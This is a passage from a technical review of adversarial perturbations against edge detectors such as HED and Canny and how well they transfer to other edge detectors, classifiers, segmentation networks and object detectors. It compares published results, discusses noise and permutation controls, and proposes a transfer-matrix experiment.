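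Two perturbations with the same maximum change can differ in visibility. Winter and colleagues measured visibility with LPIPS, which compares the internal values that two images produce in a trained network and agrees better with human judgement than pixel differences do. OSFD has the smallest maximum change of the attacks they tested, but its LPIPS distance is 0.19, compared with 0.11 for EBAD with a limit of 10.

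They also found that resizing an image can undo much of an attack. The AFOG attack resizes each photograph before computing the perturbation. DETR, an object detector, scored 80.3 on clean images and 13.2 on attacked images left at the new size, but 66.6 when the attacked images were returned to their original size. An attacker who has to supply ordinary image files would achieve only the smaller effect.

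Letting the budget vary can also be justified. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, studied networks that predict how regions of the human brain respond to pictures. With a fixed budget, perturbations computed on standard networks had little effect on the other networks. Perturbations from networks trained to resist attacks transferred somewhat better, but many were too weak to change the predictions of even the network they were computed on by much.

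The researchers then increased the budget for each source until every perturbation had the same effect on its own source. The resistant networks needed much larger perturbations, which transferred reliably. Random noise of the same size could not fully account for this transfer. Matching the effect is a better test of whether two models respond to the same changes than fixing the budget, which shows what an attacker can do without being noticed. Because the matched perturbations differ in size, each source needs its own noise control.

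### Controls

Almost any disturbance lowers a score a little, so a drop in the victim's score does not by itself show transfer. A permutation control estimates how much of the drop comes from the perturbation's size alone. Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation and averaged the results of three shuffles. FCN-VGG16, which scores 4.09 on attacked images, scored 65.47 with the shuffled perturbations and 65.49 on clean images. Size alone had practically no effect, which is not surprising for perturbations this small. At ε = 16, noise could lower the score much more. The drop caused by the perturbation's structure is the victim's score with the shuffled perturbation minus its score with the intact one.

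A permutation control is not enough for edge detectors, because shuffling destroys both the lines and blobs within the perturbation and their alignment with the objects in the photograph. An activation attack may draw faint lines that have real contrast, and any edge detector might mark them, even one that shares nothing with the source model. To test for this, researchers could add the perturbation computed for one photograph to another, which would preserve its internal structure but not its alignment with the scene. If it did as much damage to the second photograph, the cause would be the added texture rather than a weakness specific to the first.

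A test should also include a run with ε = 0, in which clean images go through the same resizing, rounding and saving as attacked images. Any drop in performance in this run comes from these steps.

### Human drawings or the victim's own output

The score in each cell can compare the victim's edge map with the human drawings or with the map that the victim produces for the clean photograph. Suppose people drew 1,000 boundary pixels, and a detector marks 1,000 pixels, of which 800 match. After an attack it again marks 1,000 pixels, and 780 match. Its F-score has dropped only from 0.80 to 0.78. But perhaps just 700 of the pixels it marked before are still there, because the attack removed 200 correct pixels and 100 false ones and added 180 correct pixels and 120 false ones. Measured against its own clean output, the detector scores 0.70. (The numbers are invented.)

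The comparison with the clean output picks up any change, including harmless ones, so it needs a noise control even more than the comparison with the drawings does. McNeal and Ratan Murty made the equivalent comparison for their networks by measuring how far each prediction moved from its value on the clean picture.

The attacker also needs a reference map, and a real attacker would not have human-drawn edges for a new photograph. Cosgrove and Yuille used HED's own output as the reference for the ImageNet photographs on which they tested classifiers, because these have no human-drawn edges. A realistic test of transfer between edge detectors would likewise use the source detector's edge map of the unaltered photograph as the reference for the attack, and the human-drawn edges only for scoring.

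### What can differ between source and victim

Two models can differ in architecture, pretrained weights, fine-tuning data, and task. Evidence of transfer across one of these differences is only weak evidence of transfer across the others.

In experiments by Xie and colleagues, different training data reduced transfer only moderately. They trained two object detectors of identical design on non-overlapping sets of photographs. Perturbations made for one detector lowered the other's score from 56.0 to 25.4. In the opposite direction, the score fell from 58.7 to 30.4.

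Changing the backbone affects transfer far more. Perturbations from FCN-VGG16 lowered DeepLab-VGG16's score by 36 per cent but DeepLab-ResNet-101's by less than 3 per cent. Both DeepLab models have the same general design and were trained on the same photographs.

Sharing a backbone mattered more for transfer than sharing a task. Perturbations that Xie and colleagues computed on an object detector built on VGG16 lowered the score of the segmentation network FCN-VGG16 from 54.9 to 43.1. Perturbations from the AlexNet version of the same segmentation network, which shares the task but not the backbone, lowered it only to 54.1.

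Xie and colleagues conclude that perturbations are closely tied to a network's architecture. However, networks built on VGG16 usually start from the same published ImageNet weights, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of a shared architecture from that of shared starting weights.

A result from Winter and colleagues suggests that a shared design is not enough for an attack to transfer fully. They tested TOG, an older attack on object detectors, on two implementations of the same detector, YOLOv3. The attack lowered the score of the implementation it was computed on from 78.7 to 1.9. The score of the other implementation, which has its own trained parameters, fell only from 75.8 to 59.5. Possible reasons include the different parameters and differences in how the two programs prepare their input.

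### Transfer between edge detectors

None of the studies described so far reports a transfer matrix for edge detectors. Cosgrove and Yuille used a single edge detector as both source and victim, and Mao and colleagues attacked each of their two edge networks directly. These studies therefore give no figure for transfer between any two of HED, RCF, BDCN, PiDiNet, EDTER and DiffusionEdge.

HED and RCF would be the easiest pair to test, but a positive result would be weak evidence of transfer across architectures. Both detectors are built on VGG16, and RCF uses every layer that HED uses. A perturbation that changes the values in those layers of HED is likely to change much the same values in RCF. Only the small final layers, which turn these values into an edge map, are specific to each detector. In the segmentation results, the comparable pair is FCN-VGG16 and DeepLab-VGG16, which had a relative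 drop of 36 per cent.

Transfer from HED to RCF would still matter in practice. If a company deployed RCF with secret parameters, an attacker who had only HED might fool it without knowing that the two share a backbone. A failure to transfer would be more surprising and more informative, since it would mean that even closely related detectors have separate weaknesses.

### From HED to Canny

Ali Borji's *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* comes closest to testing transfer between two edge detectors. Borji proposed protecting image classifiers by giving them Canny edge maps. Canny uses hard thresholds, so its output does not give an attacker a usable gradient. To test whether an attacker could get around this, he replaced Canny with HED, which gradients can pass through, and tried the adversarial images made this way on the original system.

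The attack on HED and its classifier, with ε = 8, was almost completely successful on 500 photographs from Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Borji then ran Canny on the same attacked photographs and gave the edge maps to a classifier he had trained on Canny's output.

| System | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HED and its classifier (source) | 0.793 | 0.052 | 0.003 |
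| Canny and its classifier (victim) | 0.767 | 0.542 | 0.548 |

The attacked images lower the Canny system's accuracy by 0.225 with FGSM and 0.219 with PGD, a relative loss of about 29 per cent in both cases. Chance cannot account for this loss, since with 500 photographs the sampling error of the attacked scores is about 0.04 either way. Xie and colleagues measured a similar loss between two segmentation networks with the same backbone and called it significant. Borji writes that the images do not transfer, since they do not completely fool the Canny system, but this is a strict criterion.

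It is less clear that the perturbation's structure caused the loss, because the table includes no random noise or shuffled perturbations. As a rough comparison, another of Borji's experiments tested a classifier on Canny edge maps of Imagenette. Its accuracy fell from 0.780 to about 0.60 at ε = 8, a loss of 23 per cent, under attacks that apparently did not use HED. If so, most of the 29 per cent loss may not be specific to HED.

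When Borji raised the budget from 8 to 32 in that experiment, accuracy under FGSM barely changed, from 0.599 to 0.598. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs, the corresponding system fell from 0.490 on clean images to 0.258 at both budgets. A perturbation four times as large would normally do more damage, so the constant loss could instead come from a difference in how the program prepared clean and attacked images. It is unknown whether such a difference affected the HED-to-Canny test, but a run with ε = 0 would have settled it.

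The test also does not show whether the attack transfers between the edge detectors themselves. Borji targeted and scored the class label, and did not report how accurate either detector's edge maps were after the attack. HED's maps contain continuous values, so an attacker could pass small changes through them that mislead the classifier but leave the visible edges almost intact. Canny's maps contain only edge and non-edge pixels, so a change that does not cross a threshold disappears. Borji suggests that this difference may explain why the HED system is easy to fool.

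He also trained a small network to imitate Canny's output on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Attacks on that network and its classifier were very effective, but a classifier that used the real Canny maps kept a high accuracy on the same images. This is better evidence against transfer, because the attacked network was trained to copy Canny. However, the digits are bright strokes on a black background, with much stronger edges than most in photographs. A moderate perturbation can hardly remove such a stroke, so the result may not hold for natural scenes.

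### Transfer to newer designs

Whether attacks transfer from a convolutional edge detector to a transformer such as EDTER is also an open question. The best available comparison is the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, which applies the same tests to several attacks on object detectors. All the detectors were trained on COCO and tested on photographs from VOC2007. The table gives the relative drop in mean average precision, the standard score for object detection. It includes OSFD, an attack that distorts the features inside the source network, with three source networks.

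| Victim | Backbone | Clean score | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Faster R-CNN | OSFD from Mask R-CNN | EBAD on YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | DarkNet-53 | 75.8 | 91.3% | 70.4% | 67.3% | 74.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 79.3 | 90.7% | 95.7% | 89.8% | 72.5% |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 78.9 | 92.6% | 96.7% | 88.7% | 39.0% |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 89.5% | 93.4% | 89.8% | 53.9% |
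| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 86.9 | 85.5% | 77.6% | 99.4% | 17.1% |
| YOLOX | CSPNet | 87.5 | 84.3% | 70.2% | 76.1% | 12.1% |
| DINO | Swin-L | 89.6 | 27.3% | 15.4% | 40.2% | 4.5% |

In Winter and colleagues' tests, DINO is the only transformer-based detector that resists OSFD, so their conclusion that modern attacks transfer poorly to such detectors is broader than their figures support. DETR, which uses a transformer on top of a convolutional backbone, loses about nine tenths of its score to OSFD whichever model is the source. Mask R-CNN, which has a transformer backbone in this test, loses 78 to 86 per cent when the source is convolutional. DINO has the highest clean score and a larger backbone than Mask R-CNN, so its resistance could come from its size or its training.

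EBAD, by contrast, reports much larger losses for the older detectors than for the newer ones. YOLOX, which is convolutional, loses only 12 per cent, while DETR loses 54. Whether a victim model contains a transformer therefore does not reliably predict how well it withstands transferred attacks.

The backbone again affects transfer. When the source changes from YOLOv3 to Faster R-CNN, OSFD does about 4 points more damage to FCOS and DETR, which have the same ResNet-50 backbone as Faster R-CNN. It does 8 to 14 points less damage to Mask R-CNN, YOLOX and DINO, which have different backbones. OSFD damages DINO most when the source is Mask R-CNN, whose backbone is from the same Swin family.

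OSFD also transfers strongly between unrelated backbones, at least 70 per cent in most cases, whereas Xie and colleagues had found almost no such transfer nine years earlier. The newer perturbations are larger and OSFD is designed to transfer, so the low figures from Xie and colleagues should not be used to predict transfer between edge detectors. The comparison in the 2026 benchmark does not include random noise, but noise with a maximum change of 7 is unlikely to reduce a detector's score by nine tenths.

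Transfer between edge detectors could be harder or easier than transfer between object detectors. An attack can make a box vanish by lowering a single confidence value, but it has to change an edge map at thousands of pixels, which could make transfer harder. However, all edge detectors respond to local contrast, and object detectors may not have a similar feature in common.

### The missing experiment

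A transfer matrix for edge detectors would need pairs of models that differ in as few respects as possible. The table lists models on which it would be useful to test perturbations computed on HED. All of them, like HED, detect edges.

| Victim | Architecture | Pretrained weights | Training photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HED, trained again in a different random order | same | same | same |
| HED on a second VGG16, itself trained from a new random start | same | different | same |
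| HED, trained on another set of photographs | same | same | different |
| RCF, BDCN | similar, both on VGG16 | same | same |
| HED's design on a ResNet backbone | different | different | same |
| EDTER | different | different | same |

PiDiNet would add a compact design and DiffusionEdge a diffusion-based one. All the learned detectors except DiffusionEdge could serve as sources as well as victims. Attacking DiffusionEdge would take a lot of computation, but as a victim it only has to process the finished images, ideally several times with different starting noise. Canny would serve only as a victim. It has no learned parameters, so any damage to its output must come from changes in the image's actual contrast.

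To be comparable with the published results on HED, each source should attack the 200 BSDS500 test photographs with budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The step size should shrink with the budget, and the goals should include activation, suppression and the inverse target. With nine sources and ten steps per attack, this requires 270,000 gradient computations, a modest number for networks of this size. A second series could follow McNeal and Ratan Murty and raise each source's budget until its own score falls by a fixed amount.

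One row should use a perturbation computed on several sources together, with the same total budget as the other rows. Another should randomly resize the image during the attack, which Cosgrove and Yuille borrowed from work on classifiers to improve transfer. Their published formula resizes the image but not the target map. This is harmless for activation and suppression, whose targets are uniform, but in the inverse-target attack the map has to be resized and shifted with the image to stay aligned with the edges.

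Researchers should save every attacked photograph as an ordinary image file at its original size before any victim model processes it. Each cell needs four comparison runs: clean images saved the same way, random noise of the same magnitude as the perturbation, the shuffled perturbation, and the perturbation from a different photograph.

Scores should include the ODS F-score, the F-score at the threshold that works best for the victim on clean images, and agreement with the victim's edge map for the clean image. The fixed-threshold score matters most for suppression and activation, because the ODS score partly hides their effects. Because the test set has only 200 photographs, researchers should also recompute the scores on random resamples of it to see how much they vary.

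If perturbations made on HED ruined the retrained HED but harmed the version built on a second VGG16 no more than noise did, transfer would be due to shared weights rather than shared architecture. If they damaged RCF and BDCN but not EDTER or the ResNet version, a system could gain some protection by avoiding VGG16. If Canny's score fell as far as those of the learned detectors, the perturbations would be altering the photograph's visible contrast, and transfer could be explained without considering what the networks have learned.

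## Do attacks on an edge detector also fool classifiers and segmentation networks?

Cosgrove and Yuille tested their perturbations on six image classifiers and one segmentation network. The best attack reduced the classifiers' accuracy by 44 to 80 per cent. The perturbation that makes HED detect edges that aren't there in the bighorn sheep photograph also changes VGG16's label for it from "bighorn sheep" to "Indian elephant".

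### How the test worked

The classifiers were VGG16, on which HED is built, and five ResNets with 18 to 152 layers. Cosgrove and Yuille used the publicly available weights and tested on the ImageNet validation set, which has 50,000 photographs. They measured top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the classifier's top-ranked label is correct. They used the same attack settings as in the main experiments on HED, with ε = 16.

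HED's output for each clean photograph replaced the human-drawn map, which ImageNet lacks. Only the untargeted and inverse-target attacks use this map.

Using HED's own output as the reference may weaken the untargeted attack, because the attack concentrates on pixels that are already wrong, and nearly every pixel matches that reference at the start.

Cosgrove and Yuille ran each attack with and without input diversity. With input diversity, the attack has a 50 per cent chance at each iteration of shrinking the image before computing the gradient. It picks a random width and height of up to 300 pixels, then pads the shrunken image with black to restore the original size. This is meant to produce a perturbation that works under many conditions and so is less closely fitted to the source model.

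### How much accuracy the classifiers lose

The table gives the results for the activation attack with input diversity, which Cosgrove and Yuille describe as the most transferable. Accuracies are percentages.

| Victim | Clean | Attacked | Absolute drop (points) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 71.3 | 14.3 | 56.9 | 79.9% |
| ResNet18 | 68.9 | 28.7 | 40.3 | 58.4% |
| ResNet34 | 72.8 | 34.5 | 38.2 | 52.5% |
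| ResNet50 | 75.6 | 35.0 | 40.6 | 53.7% |
| ResNet101 | 77.1 | 40.6 | 36.5 | 47.3% |
| ResNet152 | 78.0 | 43.7 | 34.3 | 43.9% |

VGG16 loses by far the most, but it is not independent of HED, whose filters were fine-tuned from VGG16's. The ResNets are therefore a better test of transfer between architectures, and they still lose 34 to 41 points.

Even the ResNets share training data with HED, because HED's backbone, like all the ResNets, first learned to classify ImageNet photographs. Cosgrove and Yuille write that the attacks transfer despite significant differences in training data, which is true of the photographs later used to train HED on edges. Testing a version of HED that had never been trained on ImageNet would show how much of the transfer depends on the shared data.

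Cosgrove and Yuille also report that shallower ResNets are affected more. ResNet50 is an exception, losing 0.3 points more than ResNet18 and 2.4 points more than ResNet34. The first gap is small enough to be sampling error, but the second is not. In relative terms, ResNet18 loses the most, but ResNet50 still loses more than ResNet34.

The claim holds better if the networks are grouped by design. ResNet18 and ResNet34 use one type of building block, and the three deeper networks use another. Within each group, the drop shrinks as depth increases. Clean accuracy also increases with depth, so the experiment cannot show whether depth or clean accuracy reduces the damage.

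### Which attacks transfer best

The next table compares the four attacks on three of the classifiers. Each cell gives the accuracy without input diversity, then with it.

| Attack on HED | VGG16 | ResNet50 | ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 75.6 | 78.0 |
| Untargeted | 25.2 / 25.7 | 46.2 / 46.8 | 53.4 / 54.0 |
| Suppression | 26.6 / 26.0 | 45.5 / 45.6 | 53.1 / 52.8 |
| Activation | 15.9 / 14.3 | 37.2 / 35.0 | 45.9 / 43.7 |
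| Inverse-target | 15.3 / 14.8 | 36.8 / 35.6 | 45.1 / 43.7 |

Cosgrove and Yuille conclude that activation attacks transfer to classifiers much better than the other types. In their results, this holds against the untargeted and suppression attacks but not against the inverse-target attack. Without input diversity, the inverse-target attack does slightly more damage than the activation attack on all six classifiers. With input diversity, each of these two attacks does more damage than the other on three classifiers, never by more than 0.6 points.

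The damage an attack does to HED's score poorly predicts the damage it does to classifiers. Activation and suppression lowered HED's ODS F-score almost equally, and the inverse-target attack lowered it far more. But activation harmed the classifiers about as much as the inverse-target attack did, and 6 to 11 points more than suppression. One reason may be that the ODS F-score does not reflect a general rise in edge probability. Another may be that the perturbations differ in size despite having the same budget. On BSDS500, the activation and inverse-target perturbations were about 10 to 19 per cent larger overall than the other two.

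Input diversity makes little difference. It improves the activation attack by 1.5 to 2.2 points and the inverse-target attack by 0.5 to 1.4, but makes the untargeted attack slightly less effective on every classifier.

### How much of the damage is noise?

Random noise at ε = 16 could also lower a classifier's accuracy, so Cosgrove and Yuille ran a permutation control in which they shuffled the pixels of the activation perturbations made without input diversity. They also attacked VGG16 and ResNet34 directly and tried those perturbations on the other classifiers. The table gives each victim's accuracy on each set of images.

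| Victim | Clean | Activation attack on HED | Same, shuffled | Attack on VGG16 | Attack on ResNet34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 71.3 | 15.9 | 65.1 | 2.3 | 65.8 |
| ResNet18 | 68.9 | 30.3 | 64.3 | 64.0 | 59.8 |
| ResNet34 | 72.8 | 36.4 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 0.5 |
| ResNet50 | 75.6 | 37.2 | 71.4 | 71.4 | 67.9 |
| ResNet101 | 77.1 | 42.3 | 73.7 | 73.7 | 70.3 |
| ResNet152 | 78.0 | 45.9 | 74.9 | 74.9 | 72.0 |

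The shuffled perturbations lowered the classifiers' performance by 3 to 6 points, roughly a tenth of the drop caused by the intact ones. The remaining 29 to 49 points of that drop come from how the perturbation is arranged. This result, from a large test set, is strong evidence that the attacks do transfer to classifiers.

For the two victims also attacked directly, the perturbation computed on HED causes 80 per cent of the white-box drop on VGG16 and 50 per cent on ResNet34. An attacker with only HED can thus do about half as much damage to ResNet34 as one who has its parameters.

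Cosgrove and Yuille did not try perturbations taken from a different photograph, so the classifiers may be reacting to any added texture rather than to a pattern fitted to the photograph.

### Segmentation

The segmentation network was DeepLabv3+, which assigns an object class to every pixel. Cosgrove and Yuille used a version with an Xception-65 backbone, trained on two photograph collections, COCO and PASCAL VOC 2012. They tested it on the PASCAL VOC validation set. The score is again mean intersection over union, here on a scale of 0 to 1.

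| Attack on HED | Score | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.822 | – | – |
| Untargeted | 0.648 | 0.174 | 21% |
| Suppression | 0.681 | 0.141 | 17% |
| Suppression with input diversity | 0.735 | 0.087 | 11% |
| Activation | 0.553 | 0.269 | 33% |
| Activation with input diversity | 0.603 | 0.219 | 27% |
| Activation, shuffled | 0.775 | 0.047 | 6% |

Activation is again the most harmful attack tested, although the results do not include the inverse-target attack. Shuffling removes more than four fifths of the damage. In Cosgrove and Yuille's example, the network no longer recognises a sofa, though they note that it still detects many of the objects in the attacked scenes.

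They conclude that the attacks transfer less to segmentation than to classification. The same activation attack reduces the ResNets' accuracy by 41 to 56 per cent and DeepLabv3+'s score by 33 per cent. But the measures differ, because a classifier's answer is either right or wrong, while a predicted region can be partly right. DeepLabv3+ also has a different backbone and different training data. The smaller loss may therefore have little to do with the task.

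Input diversity weakens both attacks it was combined with, removing about a fifth of the activation attack's damage and almost two fifths of the suppression attack's. Cosgrove and Yuille do not explain why, but the cause may be how much the images are shrunk. The random width and height average 150 pixels each, and a typical PASCAL VOC photograph measures 500 by 375, so the shrunken version covers only about an eighth of the original area on average. Half of the gradients would then come from a much smaller picture than the one DeepLabv3+ receives, and a network that has to place boundaries precisely may depend more on fine detail than a classifier does.

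### Do attacks on classifiers transfer less well?

Cosgrove and Yuille also claim that edge attacks transfer to other networks and attacks on classifiers do not. They attacked VGG16 and ResNet34 directly, using the same method, budget, step size and number of iterations as for HED, but following the gradient of the classification loss. Each attack almost completely defeated the network it was computed on, but ResNet18 still scored 64.0 per cent under the VGG16 perturbations, compared with 64.3 per cent under shuffled edge perturbations. The two scores differ by less than half a point on all five ResNets, so the VGG16 perturbations appear to do no more damage than noise.

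In Cosgrove and Yuille's experiment, perturbations from ResNet34 reduced ResNet18's accuracy by only 9 points, or 13 per cent, which is surprisingly little. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, tested transfer between all 306 ordered pairs of 18 ImageNet classifiers. With one iterative attack, transfer between ResNets of different depths was close to 100 per cent. VGG16 and VGG19 were the best sources with every attack method tried, and perturbations made on them transferred well to all the other networks.

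Su and colleagues gave their iterative attacks a larger budget than ε = 16, from 0.1 to 0.3 of the pixel range, or about 26 to 77 grey levels. Transfer improved as the budget grew, so their rates would be lower at ε = 16. Noise of up to 77 grey levels would also cause many errors by itself, but it would not explain why attacks made on VGG networks transferred better than the rest. Their results make it unlikely that transfer from VGG16 to the ResNets would vanish at ε = 16.

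Some evidence points the other way. *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection* (2018) reports that VGG16 gave the original label to an image altered to fool ResNet50, with similar results in the reverse direction and with other networks. However, these attacks were targeted, meaning they aimed for one particular wrong label. Su and colleagues found that targeted attacks transfer far less well than untargeted ones, and Cosgrove and Yuille's attacks on classifiers were untargeted.

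A limited search found no published rate for transfer from VGG16 to a ResNet at ε = 16, so the strength of this baseline is uncertain. The activation attack on HED lowers ResNet18's score by 39 points. If a well-tuned attack on VGG16 lowered the score nearly as much, edge attacks would not transfer unusually well.

The baseline may be weak partly because Cosgrove and Yuille tried only one variant of the attack on the classifiers, compared with eight on HED. Su and colleagues found that iterative attacks transfer better with fewer iterations, and that a single step transfers better still, so ten iterations may have been a poor choice. Choosing the best edge attack cannot explain the whole gap, though, because even the least transferable of the eight variants lowers ResNet18's accuracy by 32 points.

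The perturbations may also have differed in average size, even though their budgets were equal. Cosgrove and Yuille measured this size for the edge perturbations but do not report it for the attacks on classifiers.

A weak baseline would undermine only the claim that edge attacks are unusual in harming classifiers. The finding that attacks on HED harm classifiers rests instead on the comparison with clean and shuffled images.

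### Does transfer work in only one direction?

Cosgrove and Yuille also tested whether attacks on a classifier fool an edge detector. They computed perturbations on ResNet18 for the 200 BSDS500 test photographs, using the network's own labels as the reference, and ran HED on the perturbed images. They found no difference in HED's F-scores and concluded that attacks transfer only from edge detection to classification.

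The conclusion goes too far, because the attacks on classifiers barely transferred even to other classifiers. The attacks' failure on HED therefore does not indicate anything particular about edge detection. The F-score, with its refitted threshold, could also have missed changes in HED's raw output. The paper does not state whether the program resized the photographs for ResNet18 and then returned them to full size for HED. Doing so could have undone part of the attack.

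Testing transfer from VGG16 to HED would have been more informative, because the two networks have related weights. *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compares how well perturbations transfer between two networks with how well one network can be adapted to the other's task by training a simple final layer. According to its theory, each predicts the other, because both depend on how similarly the two networks' outputs change when the input changes slightly. HED is a successful adaptation of VGG16 to edge detection, so the theory gives a reason to expect perturbations to transfer between them.

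The theory applies only loosely to HED, because Xie and Tu retrained all the filters, not just a final layer, and a budget of 16 is not a small perturbation. The experimental support is also uneven. Liang and colleagues used a measure similar to the share of the white-box drop, but based on the change in the victim's output instead of its accuracy. In one experiment, they trained five network designs on one set of small photographs and adapted them to another. Designs that adapted better tended to be more vulnerable to perturbations from a network trained on the second set, with a correlation of −0.51 between this measure and the loss after adaptation. In a second experiment, which varied the training photographs and reversed the direction of the attack, the correlation was only −0.06. Each experiment compared only five networks.

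Other results show that attacks can transfer in both directions but more strongly in one. When Liang and colleagues attacked text classifiers, their measure of transfer was 0.74 from a network trained on one set of film reviews to a network trained on another, and 0.58 the other way. Another pair had little transfer in either direction, at 0.03 and 0.15. Su and colleagues found a greater imbalance between VGG16 and the classifier Inception-v2. Perturbations transferred well from VGG16 to Inception-v2, but not the other way. A one-way effect between HED and ResNet18 is therefore possible, but the published test is too weak to establish it.

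The original experiments on HED had no noise control, but the ResNet18 test also serves as a rough substitute. The ResNet18 perturbations had the same default budget of 16 and left HED's score unchanged. Unless they were much smaller on average, this suggests that HED tolerates perturbations of this size when they are not designed to fool it.

### Other tasks and newer networks

All seven victim networks in these experiments are convolutional, and the newest dates from 2018. The experiments therefore give no direct evidence about vision transformers or about foundation models, which are large networks that supply visual features for many tasks. Gupta and Passerone's review *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) lists the main uses of such models as detection, classification, segmentation, pose estimation and motion tracking, and does not include edge detection among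 them.

An attack on one task need not affect another, even if both rely on the same network. *Task Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) uses a photograph of a horse to illustrate several attacks on DINOv2, a transformer trained without human labels. An attack on classification changes the predicted class to "cow", and an attack not tied to any task changes it to "cat", but an attack on segmentation leaves it as "horse". One photograph is little evidence of how often this happens, but the result contrasts with the heavy losses that attacks on HED cause in VGG16.

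Attacks seem to transfer better between tasks that share more of a network's parameters. *Attacking All Tasks at Once Using Adversarial Examples in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) reports this result for networks that perform several visual tasks at once, in experiments on NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes. This fits the larger loss in VGG16 than in the ResNets, although HED and VGG16 have separate copies of the filters they once shared.

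The eleven Taskonomy networks of Mao and colleagues, two of which predict edges, would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could compute perturbations on each network with the same budget and apply them to the other ten. If perturbations from the edge networks did more damage than those from the other nine, and more than shuffled copies of themselves, edge detection would be an unusually good source of transferable attacks. The experiment would also show whether perturbations from other tasks damage the edge networks, which would test the one-way claim on more than one pair.

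## Why might these attacks transfer?

Perturbations computed on HED harm classifiers far more than shuffled copies of the same size do, so both kinds of network must respond to something in the perturbations' structure. Cosgrove and Yuille write that the exact reasons for the transfer are unclear. There are four main candidate explanations, and several could each account for part of the damage.

HED and the classifiers may depend on the same low-level features. Convolutional networks develop edge-like filters in their first layers whatever task they learn, and Cosgrove and Yuille reason that a network whose later layers build on edges will fail if an attack obscures those edges. HED also began as a copy of VGG16, so the attacks may exploit weights it inherited. Cosgrove and Yuille also suggest that some attacks disturb texture, such as fur or grass, which ImageNet classifiers rely on heavily.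 The most general explanation, from research on classifiers, is that networks trained on similar data learn the same faint patterns, which help to predict the right answer but are easy to alter.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Shared low-level features | Any system that uses edges suffers, even without weights or training data in common with HED |
| Inherited weights | VGG16 suffers much more than other networks, and an edge detector trained from scratch does not cause this extra damage |
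| Disturbed texture | A network that relies less on texture suffers less from every attack on HED |
| Predictive but fragile features | The more similar the features two networks have learned, the more transfer there is between them, probably in both directions |

### Inherited weights

Under the activation attack with input diversity, VGG16 loses 17 percentage points more than ResNet18. Inherited weights are a natural explanation for this gap, but they can't explain the ResNets' losses, because the ResNets share no weights with HED.

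Networks can share a training history without sharing weights. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) finds that transfer between networks that recognise faked images depends heavily on how the source and victim networks are related. A shared backbone mattered more for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for another. The four attacks on HED could likewise transfer for different reasons.

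### Transfer to hand-made edge features

If low-level features are the cause, perturbations should also harm a system whose edge features are not learned. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*. They computed perturbations on the classifier VGG16 and applied them to classifiers whose only input is a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG). Like Canny, HOG is a fixed rule. It divides a picture into small cells and records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within each cell.

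With ε = 4 on the small CIFAR-10 photographs, FGSM lowered the accuracy of one HOG classifier, a kernel support vector machine, from 74.3 to 31.0 per cent. But Hsain and colleagues measured both figures on their training photographs. On held-out photographs, the same type of classifier scored only 33.4 per cent, so much of the 74.3 per cent was memorisation, which almost any disturbance could upset. A linear classifier gives better evidence because it scored about the same on held-out photographs (41.3 per cent) as on training ones (42.0). FGSM lowered its accuracy to 27.4 per cent, a relative drop of 35 per cent.

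The experiment had no noise control, so some of this drop may come from the size of the perturbation alone. FGSM also did more damage than ten steps of PGD in every comparison. Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD fits its perturbations too closely to VGG16. A simpler possible explanation is that FGSM changes every pixel value by the full budget, while PGD changes many values by less. The results make it plausible that attacks on a network damage edge information that other systems use, but they don't show how much of the damage depends on the perturbation's structure.

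### Which depth transfers best

Cosgrove and Yuille also ran the activation attack with input diversity on one HED side output at a time. The table gives the percentage accuracy of four of the six classifiers on the attacked photographs.

| Side output attacked | Patch width (pixels) | VGG16 | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 39.0 | 46.4 | 52.3 | 58.8 |
| 2 | 14 | 25.7 | 40.2 | 47.1 | 54.8 |
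| 3 | 40 | 17.4 | 32.9 | 38.9 | 46.8 |
| 4 | 92 | 20.9 | 34.6 | 40.9 | 50.0 |
| 5 | 196 | 22.9 | 36.4 | 44.0 | 52.0 |
| All five and the fused map | – | 14.3 | 28.7 | 35.0 | 43.7 |

Attacks on the third side output transfer best to every classifier except ResNet34, where attacking the fourth does 0.2 points more damage. Attacking the full loss does more damage than attacking any single side output, but attacking the third alone does 84 to 95 per cent as much.

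The first side output is the worst one to attack, though it should be the best if transfer came only from the simplest edge filters. Attacking it still does 56 to 60 per cent of the full attack's damage on all six classifiers. Very local features therefore seem to matter, and features at the scale of an eye or a wheel seem to add to the effect.

The results also bear on whether inherited weights help the attacks transfer. VGG16 loses about 10 points more than ResNet18 when the attack targets the first side output, and 16 to 18 points more when it targets any of the others. The smaller gap at the first output would be expected if the first layers of all these networks are much alike, because having the same weights would then make less difference there. VGG16 could also be more fragile than ResNet18 in general, but it lost only 1.5 points more under the shuffled perturbations.

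Cosgrove and Yuille compare their result with attacks on the middle layers of classifiers. Huang, Katsman and colleagues, in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019), start from the observation that an ordinary attack fits its source too closely. Their method takes an image x′ that an ordinary attack has already produced from a photograph x, and uses it as a guide. If F(x) stands for the values that x produces at a chosen layer, the guide direction is

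Δ′ = F(x′) − F(x).

The method then returns to the original photograph and searches, within the same perturbation budget, for a new image x″ that maximises

(F(x″) − F(x)) · Δ′.

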